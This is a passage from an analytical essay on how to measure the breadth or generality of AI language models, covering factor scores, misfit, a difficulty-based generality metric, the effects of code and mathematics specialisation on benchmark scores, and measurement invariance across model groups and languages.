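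Standardising the scores hides any weakness that the whole population shares. Suppose the fourth test consisted of spatial puzzles instead of biology questions, and the average system solved only 5% of them. A generalist that solved 5% would have a standard score of 0, the same as if it had scored 90% on a history test with an average of 90%. Its profile would be flat even though it solved few of the puzzles.

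Standard scores can also exaggerate small differences. If history scores average 90% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the specialist's −1 means it got 88%. Few people would call a system narrow for that. The raw scores are necessary to tell whether a low standard score reflects a serious weakness or only a small spread in the systems' scores.

A system's standard scores also depend on which systems it is compared with. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that adding many copies of an unusual agent to a population can make the other agents the unusual ones. If copies of the code specialist made up half of the population, its standard scores would change from (3, −1, −1, −1) to about (0.9, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), even though its answers were the same.

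Finally, misfit measures unevenness only across the tests in the battery. If the same specialist took four similar coding tests, it might score (3, 3, 3, 3). Its factor score would then be 3.3 and its misfit 0, so it would look like an outstanding generalist.

### Measuring breadth by difficulty

The generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoids some of these problems by comparing a system's successes with task difficulty instead of with other systems' scores. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, and M is the same area weighted by difficulty. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and a smaller spread means greater generality.

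To apply this to the example, let difficulty run from 0 to 10, with equally many questions from each subject at every level. The generalist solves everything up to difficulty 5 in all four subjects. The specialist reaches difficulty 8 in code and 4 in the others, which matches its scores of +3 and −1 if one standard deviation equals one unit of difficulty. It solves all the questions up to difficulty 4, and a quarter of those from 4 to 8, so

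Ψ = 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5,

M = 4²/2 + 0.25 × (8² − 4²)/2 = 8 + 6 = 14,

S = √(28 − 25) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

Both systems have a capability of 5, but the generalist has a spread of 0 and the specialist a spread of 1.73. When a system has a sharp limit in each subject, the squared spread is the variance of those limits. For the specialist, this is 12/4, which uses the same sum of squares as its misfit of 12/0.19. Unlike misfit, spread can be calculated without a population of other systems and without knowing which questions belong to which subject.

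Psychologists describe a test question by its difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates able people from less able ones, but they describe a person only by ability. An earlier paper, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), proposed generality as the test-taker's counterpart to discrimination. A general system sharply separates easy questions from hard ones, so anyone who knows the difficulty of a task can predict whether the system can do it.

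The metric also distinguishes a weak generalist from a random guesser. A system that guesses among four options gets about 25% right at every difficulty, so its capability is 2.5 and its spread is 4.3. A weak generalist that solves everything up to difficulty 2.5 has the same capability but no spread. To compare results across different ranges of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version that is 1 for a system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder, 0 for one that does equally well at every difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

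They tested it by having 48 people and 12 computer programs continue or fill in series of letters. They measured difficulty using the theory of computation, independently of how many people solved each problem. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their kind of pattern and failed simple ones that followed another, a specialization that an average score would not show.

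The main objection is that the result depends on how the analyst defines difficulty. Suppose the analyst halves the difficulty ratings of the code questions and gives the four subjects equal weight at each difficulty. The specialist's limit in code falls from 8 to 4, the same as in its other subjects, so it becomes perfectly general. The generalist's limit in code falls from 5 to 2.5, which gives it a spread of 1.08 and makes it the less general of the two, even though neither system's answers have changed.

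With real data too, which system counts as most general can depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species, and measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. The first was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to other species. By this measure, the most general program was a type of decision tree. The second was the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, which made the most general program a support vector machine, a quite different kind of program. If measures of difficulty disagree within one small task, it will be much harder to decide whether a coding problem is as difficult as a question about medieval law. Analysts can instead define difficulty by how many systems fail a task, but then the results again depend on which systems are in the population.

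A large spread is also ambiguous without subject labels. If a system's success rate in every subject falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 2 to zero at difficulty 8, its capability is 5 and its spread is √3, the same as the specialist's. But this system is equally good at all four subjects, so its spread reflects inconsistent performance rather than narrowness.

Like misfit, the metric applies only to the tasks included. Twelve chess programs at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship had an average normalised generality of 0.73, with difficulty measured by the opponent's strength. The people who solved the maze puzzles averaged only 0.31. The chess programs were general in the sense that they usually beat weaker opponents and lost to stronger ones, but the metric does not measure whether they could do anything except play chess.

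### Three classification rules

A rule could classify a system as general or narrow by its factor score or by the unevenness of its results, measured as misfit. Another option is to report level, profile and coverage together instead of a single label. The table applies the first two rules to four systems. The first counts a system as general if its factor score is at least 1, and the second if its misfit is at most 7.8.

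| System | Scores | Factor score | Misfit | General by factor score? | General by misfit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average generalist | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Code specialist | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 63 | No | No |
| Weak in everything | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2.2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Strong in everything, especially code | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 36 | Yes | No |

The factor-score rule treats the specialist and the average generalist identically, so it cannot detect narrowness. It measures level of performance, and a specialist can pass if one of its scores is high enough. A system with scores of (4, 0, 0, 0) has a factor score of 1.1 and passes, while one with 0.85 on all four tests has a factor score of 0.94 and fails. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) raises the same difficulty about AI competitions with many tasks. Organisers use these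 competitions to discourage specialisation, but it is unclear whether the methods that perform best are also the most general.

The unevenness rule separates the specialist from the generalist, but its result for the last system in the table is hard to defend. That system scores higher than the average generalist on every test, yet the rule classifies it as narrow because its lead in code is so large. If a developer improved a system's code skill without lowering any other score, its label could change from general to narrow.

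A report of level, profile and coverage would avoid both errors. For the specialist, it would give a factor score of 0, a code score three standard deviations above the mean, three other scores each one standard deviation below the mean, and a misfit of 63, where 3 is typical. It would name the comparison systems. It would also include the raw scores, so that readers could see whether the low results were serious weaknesses. Finally, it would state that the battery covered only four subjects and did not test images or long practical tasks, for example.

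The disadvantage of such a report is that it does not give a yes or no answer, which a buyer or regulator may need. In that case, the purpose of the decision can determine the rule. A company that wants an assistant for legal history could require minimum scores in law and history and ignore code. The specialist might fail this requirement and pass one for a software team, and the two decisions would not contradict each other.

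### Systems near a cut-off

Any cut-off will misclassify some systems because of measurement error. With four tests, the standard error of the factor score is

√(0.19 / (4 × 0.81)) ≈ 0.24.

A system whose true position is 0.9 therefore has about a one in three chance of scoring above a threshold of 1, and a system at 1.1 has about the same chance of scoring below it. If positions are normally distributed, nearly a quarter of all systems lie within two standard errors of that threshold. Sixteen tests of the same quality would halve the standard error.

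Calling a system misclassified assumes that it has a true position on the general factor. Borsboom and colleagues argue that estimating a latent variable makes sense only if the variable is real. If the general factor only summarizes separate skills, the threshold between general and narrow systems is a convention about an average score. Analysts can still estimate how much that average would change with other questions, but they cannot settle a borderline case by appealing to a hidden general ability.

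Measurement error makes profiles look more uneven on average. Suppose that each test has 200 questions, that a system answers 70% correctly, and that systems' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance then typically moves each score by about 3.2 points, or 0.22 standard deviations. A system whose misfit would be 7.8 without this error would average about 8.5 with it, and its misfit would typically vary by almost 3 from one set of questions to another. Shorter tests would raise the average further, so a developer could make a system look more specialised by testing it on fewer questions.

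The cut-off of 7.8 is arbitrary. It comes from the convention of accepting a 5% error rate, so it would flag about 30 of 591 systems even if all of them followed the one-factor model exactly. A 1% rate would raise the cut-off to 11.3. The one-factor model also fits real benchmark data imperfectly, so the theoretical distribution of misfit may be wrong. Comparing a system's misfit with the values observed in a population of generalists would be better, but someone would still have to decide how much unevenness counts as ordinary.

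A specialist with a misfit of 63 is far from any of these cut-offs, so error hardly affects its classification. Systems with a moderate strength are harder to classify. A system that scores 1.4 standard deviations higher in code than in the other three subjects, where its scores are equal, is at the 5% cut-off. Calling it narrow and a nearly identical system general would present a small difference in degree as a difference in kind.

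### When the factor score is useful

Ilić and Gignac argue that finding a general factor would be evidence that language models may have capabilities beyond narrow specialisation, and would justify using overall scores to compare them. Evidence of broader capabilities in the population of models does not carry over to every model in it. Their case for overall scores is more useful for judging one system, because a factor score can predict how well that system will do on a test it has not taken.

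Suppose that a fifth test, in economics, also has a loading of 0.9. For systems like those in the sample, scores on the first four tests explain

4 × 0.81² / (1 + 3 × 0.81) ≈ 0.77

of the variance in the fifth. By coincidence, this is the share that Zhu found when predicting a missing benchmark from the average of eleven others. The typical prediction error falls from 1 standard deviation, without any information about the system, to 0.48. This is a large improvement for a single number, and a company choosing among ordinary generalists might save a great deal of testing by relying on it.

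A single factor also predicts answers to individual questions well. Hardy and colleagues found it nearly as accurate as the bifactor model. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the fact that some questions are hard for all models. The sample used to fit the factor included the models whose answers it predicted, so the result supports predictions for similar models but not for unusual ones.

For both systems in the example, the predicted economics score is 0, with a 95% range from about −0.95 to 0.95. That prediction is sensible for the generalist, but the specialist scored −1 in history, law and biology, so its economics score may well be close to −1, just outside the range. If the fifth test were in code instead, the specialist might score close to 3. Its misfit of 63 is a good reason to ignore the predicted score and test the system on economics.

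## Where code and mathematics models fall, and what specialised training does

Code models take many of the same benchmarks as generalists, so researchers can compare their scores directly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) includes several families of code models in a principal component analysis of 77 models. All 77 are weak by the standards of 2026, and their positions in the analysis are mainly of historical interest, but the published scores come from standardised tests and cover both specialists and the generalists developers built them from.

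### Code models in a space of three components

A family here is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Four of the 21 families, with 14 of the 77 models, specialise in code: Code Llama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder. The battery had eight benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge, GSM8K tests arithmetic and HumanEval tests programming. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In Winogrande, a model identifies which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and XWinograd uses the same task in several languages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

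The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. The first, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability, is a weighted average of all eight scores. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. They subtracted each benchmark's mean but did not divide by its standard deviation, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more, and the 80% is not directly comparable with shares of variance calculated from standardised scores. The models also range from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range strengthens the first component.

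Three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, give a model's position in this space. Measured from the benchmark's mean, its score on benchmark *i* is approximately

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ + γᵢ₂S₂ + γᵢ₃S₃,

where the γs are the benchmark's weights on the components. Within a family, each position changes roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of C, the amount of computation used in training:

Sₖ ≈ θₖ log C + νₖ.

The slopes θ and starting points ν differ between families. A family of code specialists might start with a higher score on the programming component than a family of generalists, or its score might rise faster as its developer adds computation.

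The first component closely followed the logarithm of training computation within model families, including StarCoder (R² above 0.9). It includes HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so better programming alone would raise it somewhat. But larger code models were also better at tasks that have little to do with code. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, the smallest StarCoder model (1 billion parameters) scores 34% and the largest (15.5 billion) scores 47%.

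A single number is also a poor summary of a code model's abilities. Code Llama 7B and MPT-7B, a generalist of the same size, have nearly equal averages over the seven benchmarks other than GSM8K (48.6% and 49.6%). But Code Llama scores 34% on HumanEval to MPT-7B's 16%, and 61% on HellaSwag to MPT-7B's 78%. A programming score is no better for judging breadth. Google's generalist Gemma 7B has the same HumanEval score as Code Llama 7B, but scores 66% on MMLU to Code Llama's 31%.

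Models can also be narrow in ways that their usual descriptions do not suggest. Phi-2 is a small model that Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text generated by other models. It beats Llama 2 7B by 14 percentage points on MMLU and 37 on HumanEval. But on XWinograd, which is multilingual, it scores 53%, barely above guessing, while Llama 2 7B scores 75%. This weakness would not have shown up in a battery of only English tests.

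Code models make up nearly a fifth of the sample, which probably made the programming component more prominent than it would be among generalists alone. Still, the extra components helped Ruan and colleagues predict how well models would do on other tests, and using three components gave the most reliable predictions overall. HumanEval had one of the largest weights in their predictions of performance on agentic benchmarks. This suggests that programming skill matters for agentic tasks, but it does not show that training a given model on code would make it a better agent.

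### Code Llama and the models it came from

Meta made Code Llama by training its Llama 2 models further, mainly on code. Each Code Llama model has the same architecture and earlier training as the Llama 2 model it was built from, so differences between their scores mostly reflect the additional training. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520 billion additional tokens (words or fragments of words), and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,020 billion.

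The table also includes Lemur, which another team made by training Llama 2 70B on only about 90 billion more tokens of code and text. Its scores are for a chat version, so the table compares it with Meta's chat version of Llama 2. All figures are percentages, with the generalist's score first and the specialist's second.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat → Lemur 70B Chat |
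|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 12.8 → 33.5 | 29.9 → 54.9 | 31.7 → 59.2 |
| MMLU | 43.8 → 31.1 | 69.8 → 59.7 | 63.5 → 66.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 → 39.9 | 67.3 → 56.7 | 64.6 → 67.0 |
| HellaSwag | 77.7 → 60.8 | 87.3 → 78.2 | 85.9 → 85.7 |
| Winogrande | 74.0 → 64.0 | 83.7 → 75.2 | 80.5 → 81.7 |
| XWinograd | 75.5 → 73.0 | 82.5 → 77.6 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 39.0 → 37.8 | 44.9 → 39.8 | 52.8 → 56.6 |

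Code Llama 7B gained 21 points on HumanEval and Code Llama 70B gained 25, but both lost points on all six other benchmarks, by an average of 9.4 and 8.1 points respectively. The change in TruthfulQA means little, because this benchmark does not track general ability well. The smallest model in the sample, with 70 million parameters, scores higher on it than Llama 3 70B.

The averages are similar, but the smaller model's loss was much more serious. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 2 7B scores 18.8 points above chance and Code Llama 7B only 6.1, a loss of about two-thirds of the margin. The 70B model lost less than a quarter of its margin, even though it received twice as much additional training. A larger network may have more room to learn code without overwriting other knowledge, but one pair of models at each size is too little evidence to establish this.

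The losses probably also reduced Code Llama's general component. With GSM8K excluded and the other six benchmarks weighted equally, HumanEval would need 2.7 times the weight of each for the 7B model's general component to stay the same, and 1.9 times for the 70B model.

Lemur improved at code without these losses. It scores 27 points higher than Llama 2 70B Chat on HumanEval, about the same on HellaSwag, and higher on the other four benchmarks. This comparison is less clean than the Code Llama pairs because the two chat models also received different instruction training, so some of Lemur's advantage could come from better instruction data. Still, it shows that a model can improve greatly at code and score no worse elsewhere than a comparable generalist. Lemur's developers used less than a tenth as much additional text as Meta used for Code Llama 70B, which could explain why Lemur lost less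 of its general ability.

The Code Llama pairs also show that two benchmark scores can correlate positively across models even when specialising a model raises one and lowers the other. In both Llama 2 and Code Llama, the 70B model scores higher than the 7B model on HumanEval and HellaSwag. At either size, Code Llama scores higher than Llama 2 on HumanEval but lower on HellaSwag. In Ruan and colleagues' equation, both families move up the general component with more computation, but they start from different places. Adding more sizes of both families to a sample would strengthen the positive correlation without changing the trade-off within each pair.

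### Domain-tuned models on the later leaderboard

*AI Cartography* offers a more recent and much larger comparison, having fitted the bifactor model to the later Hugging Face leaderboard. People who submit a model to this leaderboard can label it as fine-tuned for a specific domain. Hardy and colleagues used regression to estimate how such labels relate to a model's position on each factor, controlling for its number of parameters and who submitted it. The coefficient for domain-specific tuning was −1.16 on the general factor and −0.43 on the mathematics-specific factor.

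The coefficient for domain-tuned models, −1.16, is large. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the expected position on the general factor by 1.05, so −1.16 is equivalent to having about a thirteenth as many parameters. But this doesn't show that domain tuning lowers general ability by that much, because the coefficient compares domain-tuned models with a baseline category of other submissions, not with the models they came from. The other types of model also have large negative coefficients.

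| Type of model | General factor | Mathematics-specific factor |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific tuning | −1.16 | −0.43 |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 | −0.61 |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 | −0.74 |
| Chat training | −1.05 | −0.92 |
| Merged models | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Pretrained models are the natural comparison because they have had no fine-tuning. Domain-tuned models score about the same as pretrained models on the general factor and 0.18 higher on the mathematics factor, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that domain tuning makes models worse at mathematics.

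Even the difference of 0.18 is hard to interpret, because one label covers every domain. If a fifth of the domain-tuned models were mathematics specialists that averaged 0.9 above the pretrained models on the mathematics factor, and the rest had the same average as the pretrained models, the overall difference would be 0.18, which describes neither group. None of the leaderboard's six benchmarks tests programming, so the scores could reflect any ability a code specialist lost through specialisation but not its main strength.

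The coefficients are associations, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading them as causal. They also describe the labels as noisy. The regression does not include the quality or age of the base model, so domain-tuned models could score low only because people often specialise older models. Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.98 for the general-factor coefficient, but this only shows that the coefficient hardly changes when they sample different questions, which could also be true of a comparison between the wrong groups of models.

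### One base model trained on mathematics in three ways

An experiment can avoid these problems by starting from one base model and changing only its training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied two kinds of training to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics questions from two existing collections for both.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example solutions. Huan and colleagues took the solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with the right final answer. They made one version with solutions from the larger model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and another with solutions from its ordinary mode. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Here the reward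 depended on whether the final answer was correct.

They then tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks, four other reasoning benchmarks and four that need little step-by-step reasoning. The last three columns give the scores after training.

| Benchmark | Base model | Fine-tuned, thinking | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
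| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
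| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved all twelve scores. The mathematics average rose from 27.7 to 53.8, the average for other reasoning from 30.2 to 51.0 (the paper prints 60.0, which does not match its four scores), and the last group's average from 45.7 to 53.2. Fine-tuning on solutions from thinking mode raised the mathematics average almost as much, to 49.8, but lowered the last group's average to 21.1. Fine-tuning on solutions from ordinary mode hardly helped in mathematics and also lowered the last group's scores.

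Huan and colleagues summarise the results with a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks, they average the relative gains over the base model, then divide the result by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

This index can be very misleading. On other reasoning, it is 80 for the model trained with reinforcement learning but 742 for the one fine-tuned on ordinary solutions, which gained the least in mathematics and has the lowest average in that group. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there makes it larger. ACPBench also inflates every index for other reasoning, because scores on it rise from 10.7 to around 65 or 70, a gain of more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about 15 for reinforcement learning, about zero for fine-tuning on thinking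 solutions, and −25 for fine-tuning on ordinary ones.

The ACPBench improvement is probably weak evidence of better planning. The benchmark consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the base model's score of 10.7% is worse than guessing. The model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise, and mathematics training of any kind apparently fixed this.

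The same problem could have had the opposite effect on the fine-tuned models. They scored only 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no judgement. Even a model that could not detect false statements would score about 50% by guessing. It seems more likely that the fine-tuned models wrote long solutions and never reached an answer in the expected form. Both also did worse than the base model on OlympiadBench, although it is a mathematics test. Huan and colleagues describe such losses as forgetting, but the scores alone don't show whether the models lost knowledge or changed how they answer.

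A fairer estimate of transfer leaves out ACPBench, CoQA and HaluEval, where the base model had very low scores or did worse than guessing. On the other five benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 7.1 points, about a quarter of its 26-point gain in mathematics. The gain was 15 points in graduate science, 11 in programming, 6 in common sense about time, 3 in medicine and 1 in following instructions. On the same five, fine-tuning on thinking solutions lowered scores by an average of 10.7 points, and fine-tuning on ordinary solutions lowered them by 6.4.

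These results come from one base model, with one trained model for each method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 15-point gain is much larger than that, but the 1.8-point difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on thinking solutions is smaller.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, across sizes and architectures. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence, but it reduces the chance that the controlled result is peculiar to one model.

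The reason for the difference between the methods is less certain. Huan and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less because the model learns from solutions it wrote itself. They measured how far training moved the network's internal activations, and reinforcement learning moved them least in all three groups of tasks. On mathematics, the movement was 8.5, compared with 19.2 for fine-tuning on thinking solutions. On tasks that need little reasoning, however, the movement was almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the average scores on those tasks were 53.2 and 21.1. The size of the movement therefore cannot explain the largest difference in performance. The type of movement may matter more. In mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also changed how readily it used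 many words unrelated to the task.

### Transfer, trade-offs and a shared ability

The result for reinforcement learning counts against the idea that each skill requires entirely separate investment, because the model improved at programming and science without being rewarded for either. It is plausible that the base model already had these skills and that the training only taught it to work through a problem before answering, since that habit helps on most of the reasoning benchmarks. Even then, a habit that improves performance in several domains is something those domains share, much like a common element in the sampling model.

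A single general ability, without narrower factors, fits the results less well. If training raised only that ability, scores should improve in proportion to the tests' loadings on it. Instruction following gained less than 1 point while science gained 15, so instruction following would need a very low loading. A bifactor model could explain the difference more easily by including a factor specific to instruction following. The experiment trained only one skill, so it cannot show whether training on code or history would produce the same pattern of gains.

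To control for answer format, researchers could train a copy of the base model with rewards only for putting answers in the required form, whether or not they are correct. If the mathematics-trained model outscored this copy in other subjects, that would be better evidence that learning mathematics helped with them.

The losses in Code Llama and the fine-tuned mathematics models show that specialisation can weaken a model's other abilities, but the same level of skill in a domain doesn't always come with the same losses. Huan and colleagues' two best mathematics models have the same base, learned from the same questions and differ by only 4 points in average mathematics score. On LiveCodeBench they differ by 19 points, with one scoring above the base model and the other below it. We therefore can't tell from a strong mathematics score whether a specialist got better or worse at programming.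 Knowing the training method helps, but knowing the base model's scores helps more, because they show what the model could do before specialised training.

### Models trained on code from the start

Most of the specialists in these comparisons began as general models. Meta trained Code Llama on 2 trillion tokens before specialising it, and Qwen3-14B-Base could answer questions on science and medicine before its mathematics training. If such a model does well outside its domain, it may have kept most of its earlier abilities, so its breadth is weak evidence about what a system would learn from one domain alone.

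StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder come closer to that case, because their developers trained them mainly on code from the beginning. Ruan and colleagues' data include models from both families trained with about as much computation as Llama 2 7B. The table gives computation in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations and scores as percentages.

| Model | Main training data | Computation | HumanEval | HellaSwag | Winogrande | XWinograd |
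|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | General text | 84 | 12.8 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| Code Llama 7B | General text, then code | 106 | 33.5 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Code from the start | 80 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | Code from the start | 93 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 59.5 |

The generalist does best on all three language benchmarks, Code Llama comes next, and the two models trained on code from the start do worst. StarCoderBase and Code Llama have almost the same HumanEval score, but StarCoderBase scores 14 points lower on both HellaSwag and XWinograd. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, StarCoderBase is only 6 points above chance. Much of Code Llama's breadth therefore seems to come from its earlier general training. The models also differ in size, data quality and developer, so the gaps don't measure exactly what that training contributed.

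Even these two models did not learn from code alone. Programmers write comments and documentation in ordinary language, and the developers also included some other text. This may be how DeepSeek-Coder learned enough to score 68% on XWinograd. A better test would be to train several models from scratch on the same code, with the comments removed, and vary only the amount of ordinary text. This would show how much of a code model's general ability comes from code and how much from ordinary language.

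## Whether the tests measure the same thing in specialists and generalists

Code Llama 7B scores 17 points lower on HellaSwag than the Llama 2 model it came from. This is evidence of weaker common sense only if the test works the same way for both models, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. The extra training on code could have lowered the score by making the model worse at handling prompts like HellaSwag's, without weakening its common sense. *Lost in Translation* (2026) defines measurement invariance for two versions of one test, whose scores are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. When two groups take one test, the condition is that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in each group.

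### The group model and its levels

To check for invariance, the analyst writes the factor model with an intercept and lets its parameters differ between groups. For one test and a system in group *g*,

y = ν_g + λ_g η + ε.

The intercept ν_g is the predicted score for a system in group g whose factor position η is zero. The loading λ_g and the remainder ε work as in the one-factor equation. Four things can be equal across groups, and each additional equality allows a further comparison.

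| What is equal in both groups | Usual name | What the analyst can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests reflect which factors | Configural | Only the general structure |
| Also the loadings | Metric | How widely ability varies in each group, and how strongly it relates to something else, such as training computation |
| Also the intercepts | Scalar | Average ability, and the factor scores of systems from different groups |
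| Also the residual variances | Strict | The full spread of raw scores, which are then equally precise in both groups |

Analysts usually add these equalities in order and check whether the model's fit gets noticeably worse. Comparing a specialist's factor score with a generalist's requires equal intercepts, so finding a general factor in both groups is not enough.

Unequal loadings distort estimates of ability differences within a group. Suppose a history test has a loading of 0.9 among generalists but 0.45 among code specialists. Two specialists who differ by 2 units of ability will differ by 0.9 in score, and an analyst who uses the generalists' loading will conclude that they differ by only 1 unit.

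Unequal intercepts distort differences between groups. Suppose two groups have the same average ability, but one was trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions laid out like those in the test, which raises its intercept by 0.5. An analyst who assumes equal intercepts attributes the higher scores to ability and solves 0.9η = 0.5. The group then appears 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 units more able than it is.

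If only one of four tests uses the familiar format, the apparent advantage shrinks to 0.5/(4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14 units, and that test stands out from the other three. If all four use it, the full 0.56 remains, and nothing in the scores distinguishes the bias from a real advantage of 0.56, which would also raise all four by 0.5. A statistical check for invariance can therefore find a test that behaves differently from the rest of the battery, but not a bias that the whole battery shares.

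### Format effects in real benchmark data

The letter of the correct answer can affect how a model scores. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BBH. Two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B differed by 17 correct answers over the whole benchmark, and by 4 on a set of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. But within that set, one version did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

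Luo and colleagues added a term to a standard statistical model of test answers for each AI model's tendency to do well or badly on questions with a particular correct answer. In the notation above, this term shifts the intercept for one AI model on one kind of question. They then ranked the AI models with and without these tendencies. Leaving out the tendencies moved two AI models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers hundreds of places in opposite directions.

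Questions with different correct answers may also differ in content, so the term could include some real skill. To examine the role of format, the researchers gave 18 models 2,399 questions from four benchmarks and varied how they presented and scored the options. Questions grouped more strongly by correct answer when the researchers scored the option's label, such as "(B)", than when they scored its full text. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so some of the pattern must come from the scoring.

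These are tendencies of individual models, and they would bias a comparison between specialists and generalists only if specialised training often produced the same one in many models. This is plausible for mathematics models, for example, which are mostly trained to produce numbers rather than choose letters, but Luo and colleagues did not compare models grouped by training.

### Differential item functioning

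Psychologists often check invariance one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability. The comparison has to be between people of equal ability because one group may know more than the other. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write science assessments, points out that two groups can have significantly different total scores even when no question is biased.

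*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) outlines a classical method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. The analyst sorts test-takers into bands by score and compares specialists with generalists within each band. If 80% of the specialists and 60% of the generalists in one band answer a question correctly, their odds of a correct answer are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The procedure combines the odds ratios from all the bands into one, and a value of 1 means no difference between the groups.

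A ratio can be statistically significant even when the difference is too small to matter. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes that large samples produce significant results for minimal differences that barely affect total scores, and that different methods can flag different questions. The size of the shift is therefore at least as important as the number of flagged questions.

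### Tests across languages, developers and model families

The largest shifts reported for language models come from translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same 250 school arithmetic problems from the MGSM benchmark in eleven languages, and gave 103 models a translated version of MMLU in seven languages. For each language, they measured how much harder or easier each question became relative to English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). The highest rate was 69%, for MMLU in Swahili. Among the flagged questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points.

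These percentages exclude the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, which the researchers used as the basis for comparison. If none of those had shifted, the rates over all questions would be about 36% and 24%. The significance tests also appear to treat the models as independent, although many leaderboard models share a base model, so some questions may be wrongly flagged. Even so, the average shifts are large, at 1.14 logits (units of log-odds) for MGSM and 1.50 for MMLU.

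This study compares language versions of a test taken by the same models. It shows that a question can function differently across languages even when the arithmetic stays the same, but it does not show whether two kinds of model can be compared on one version.

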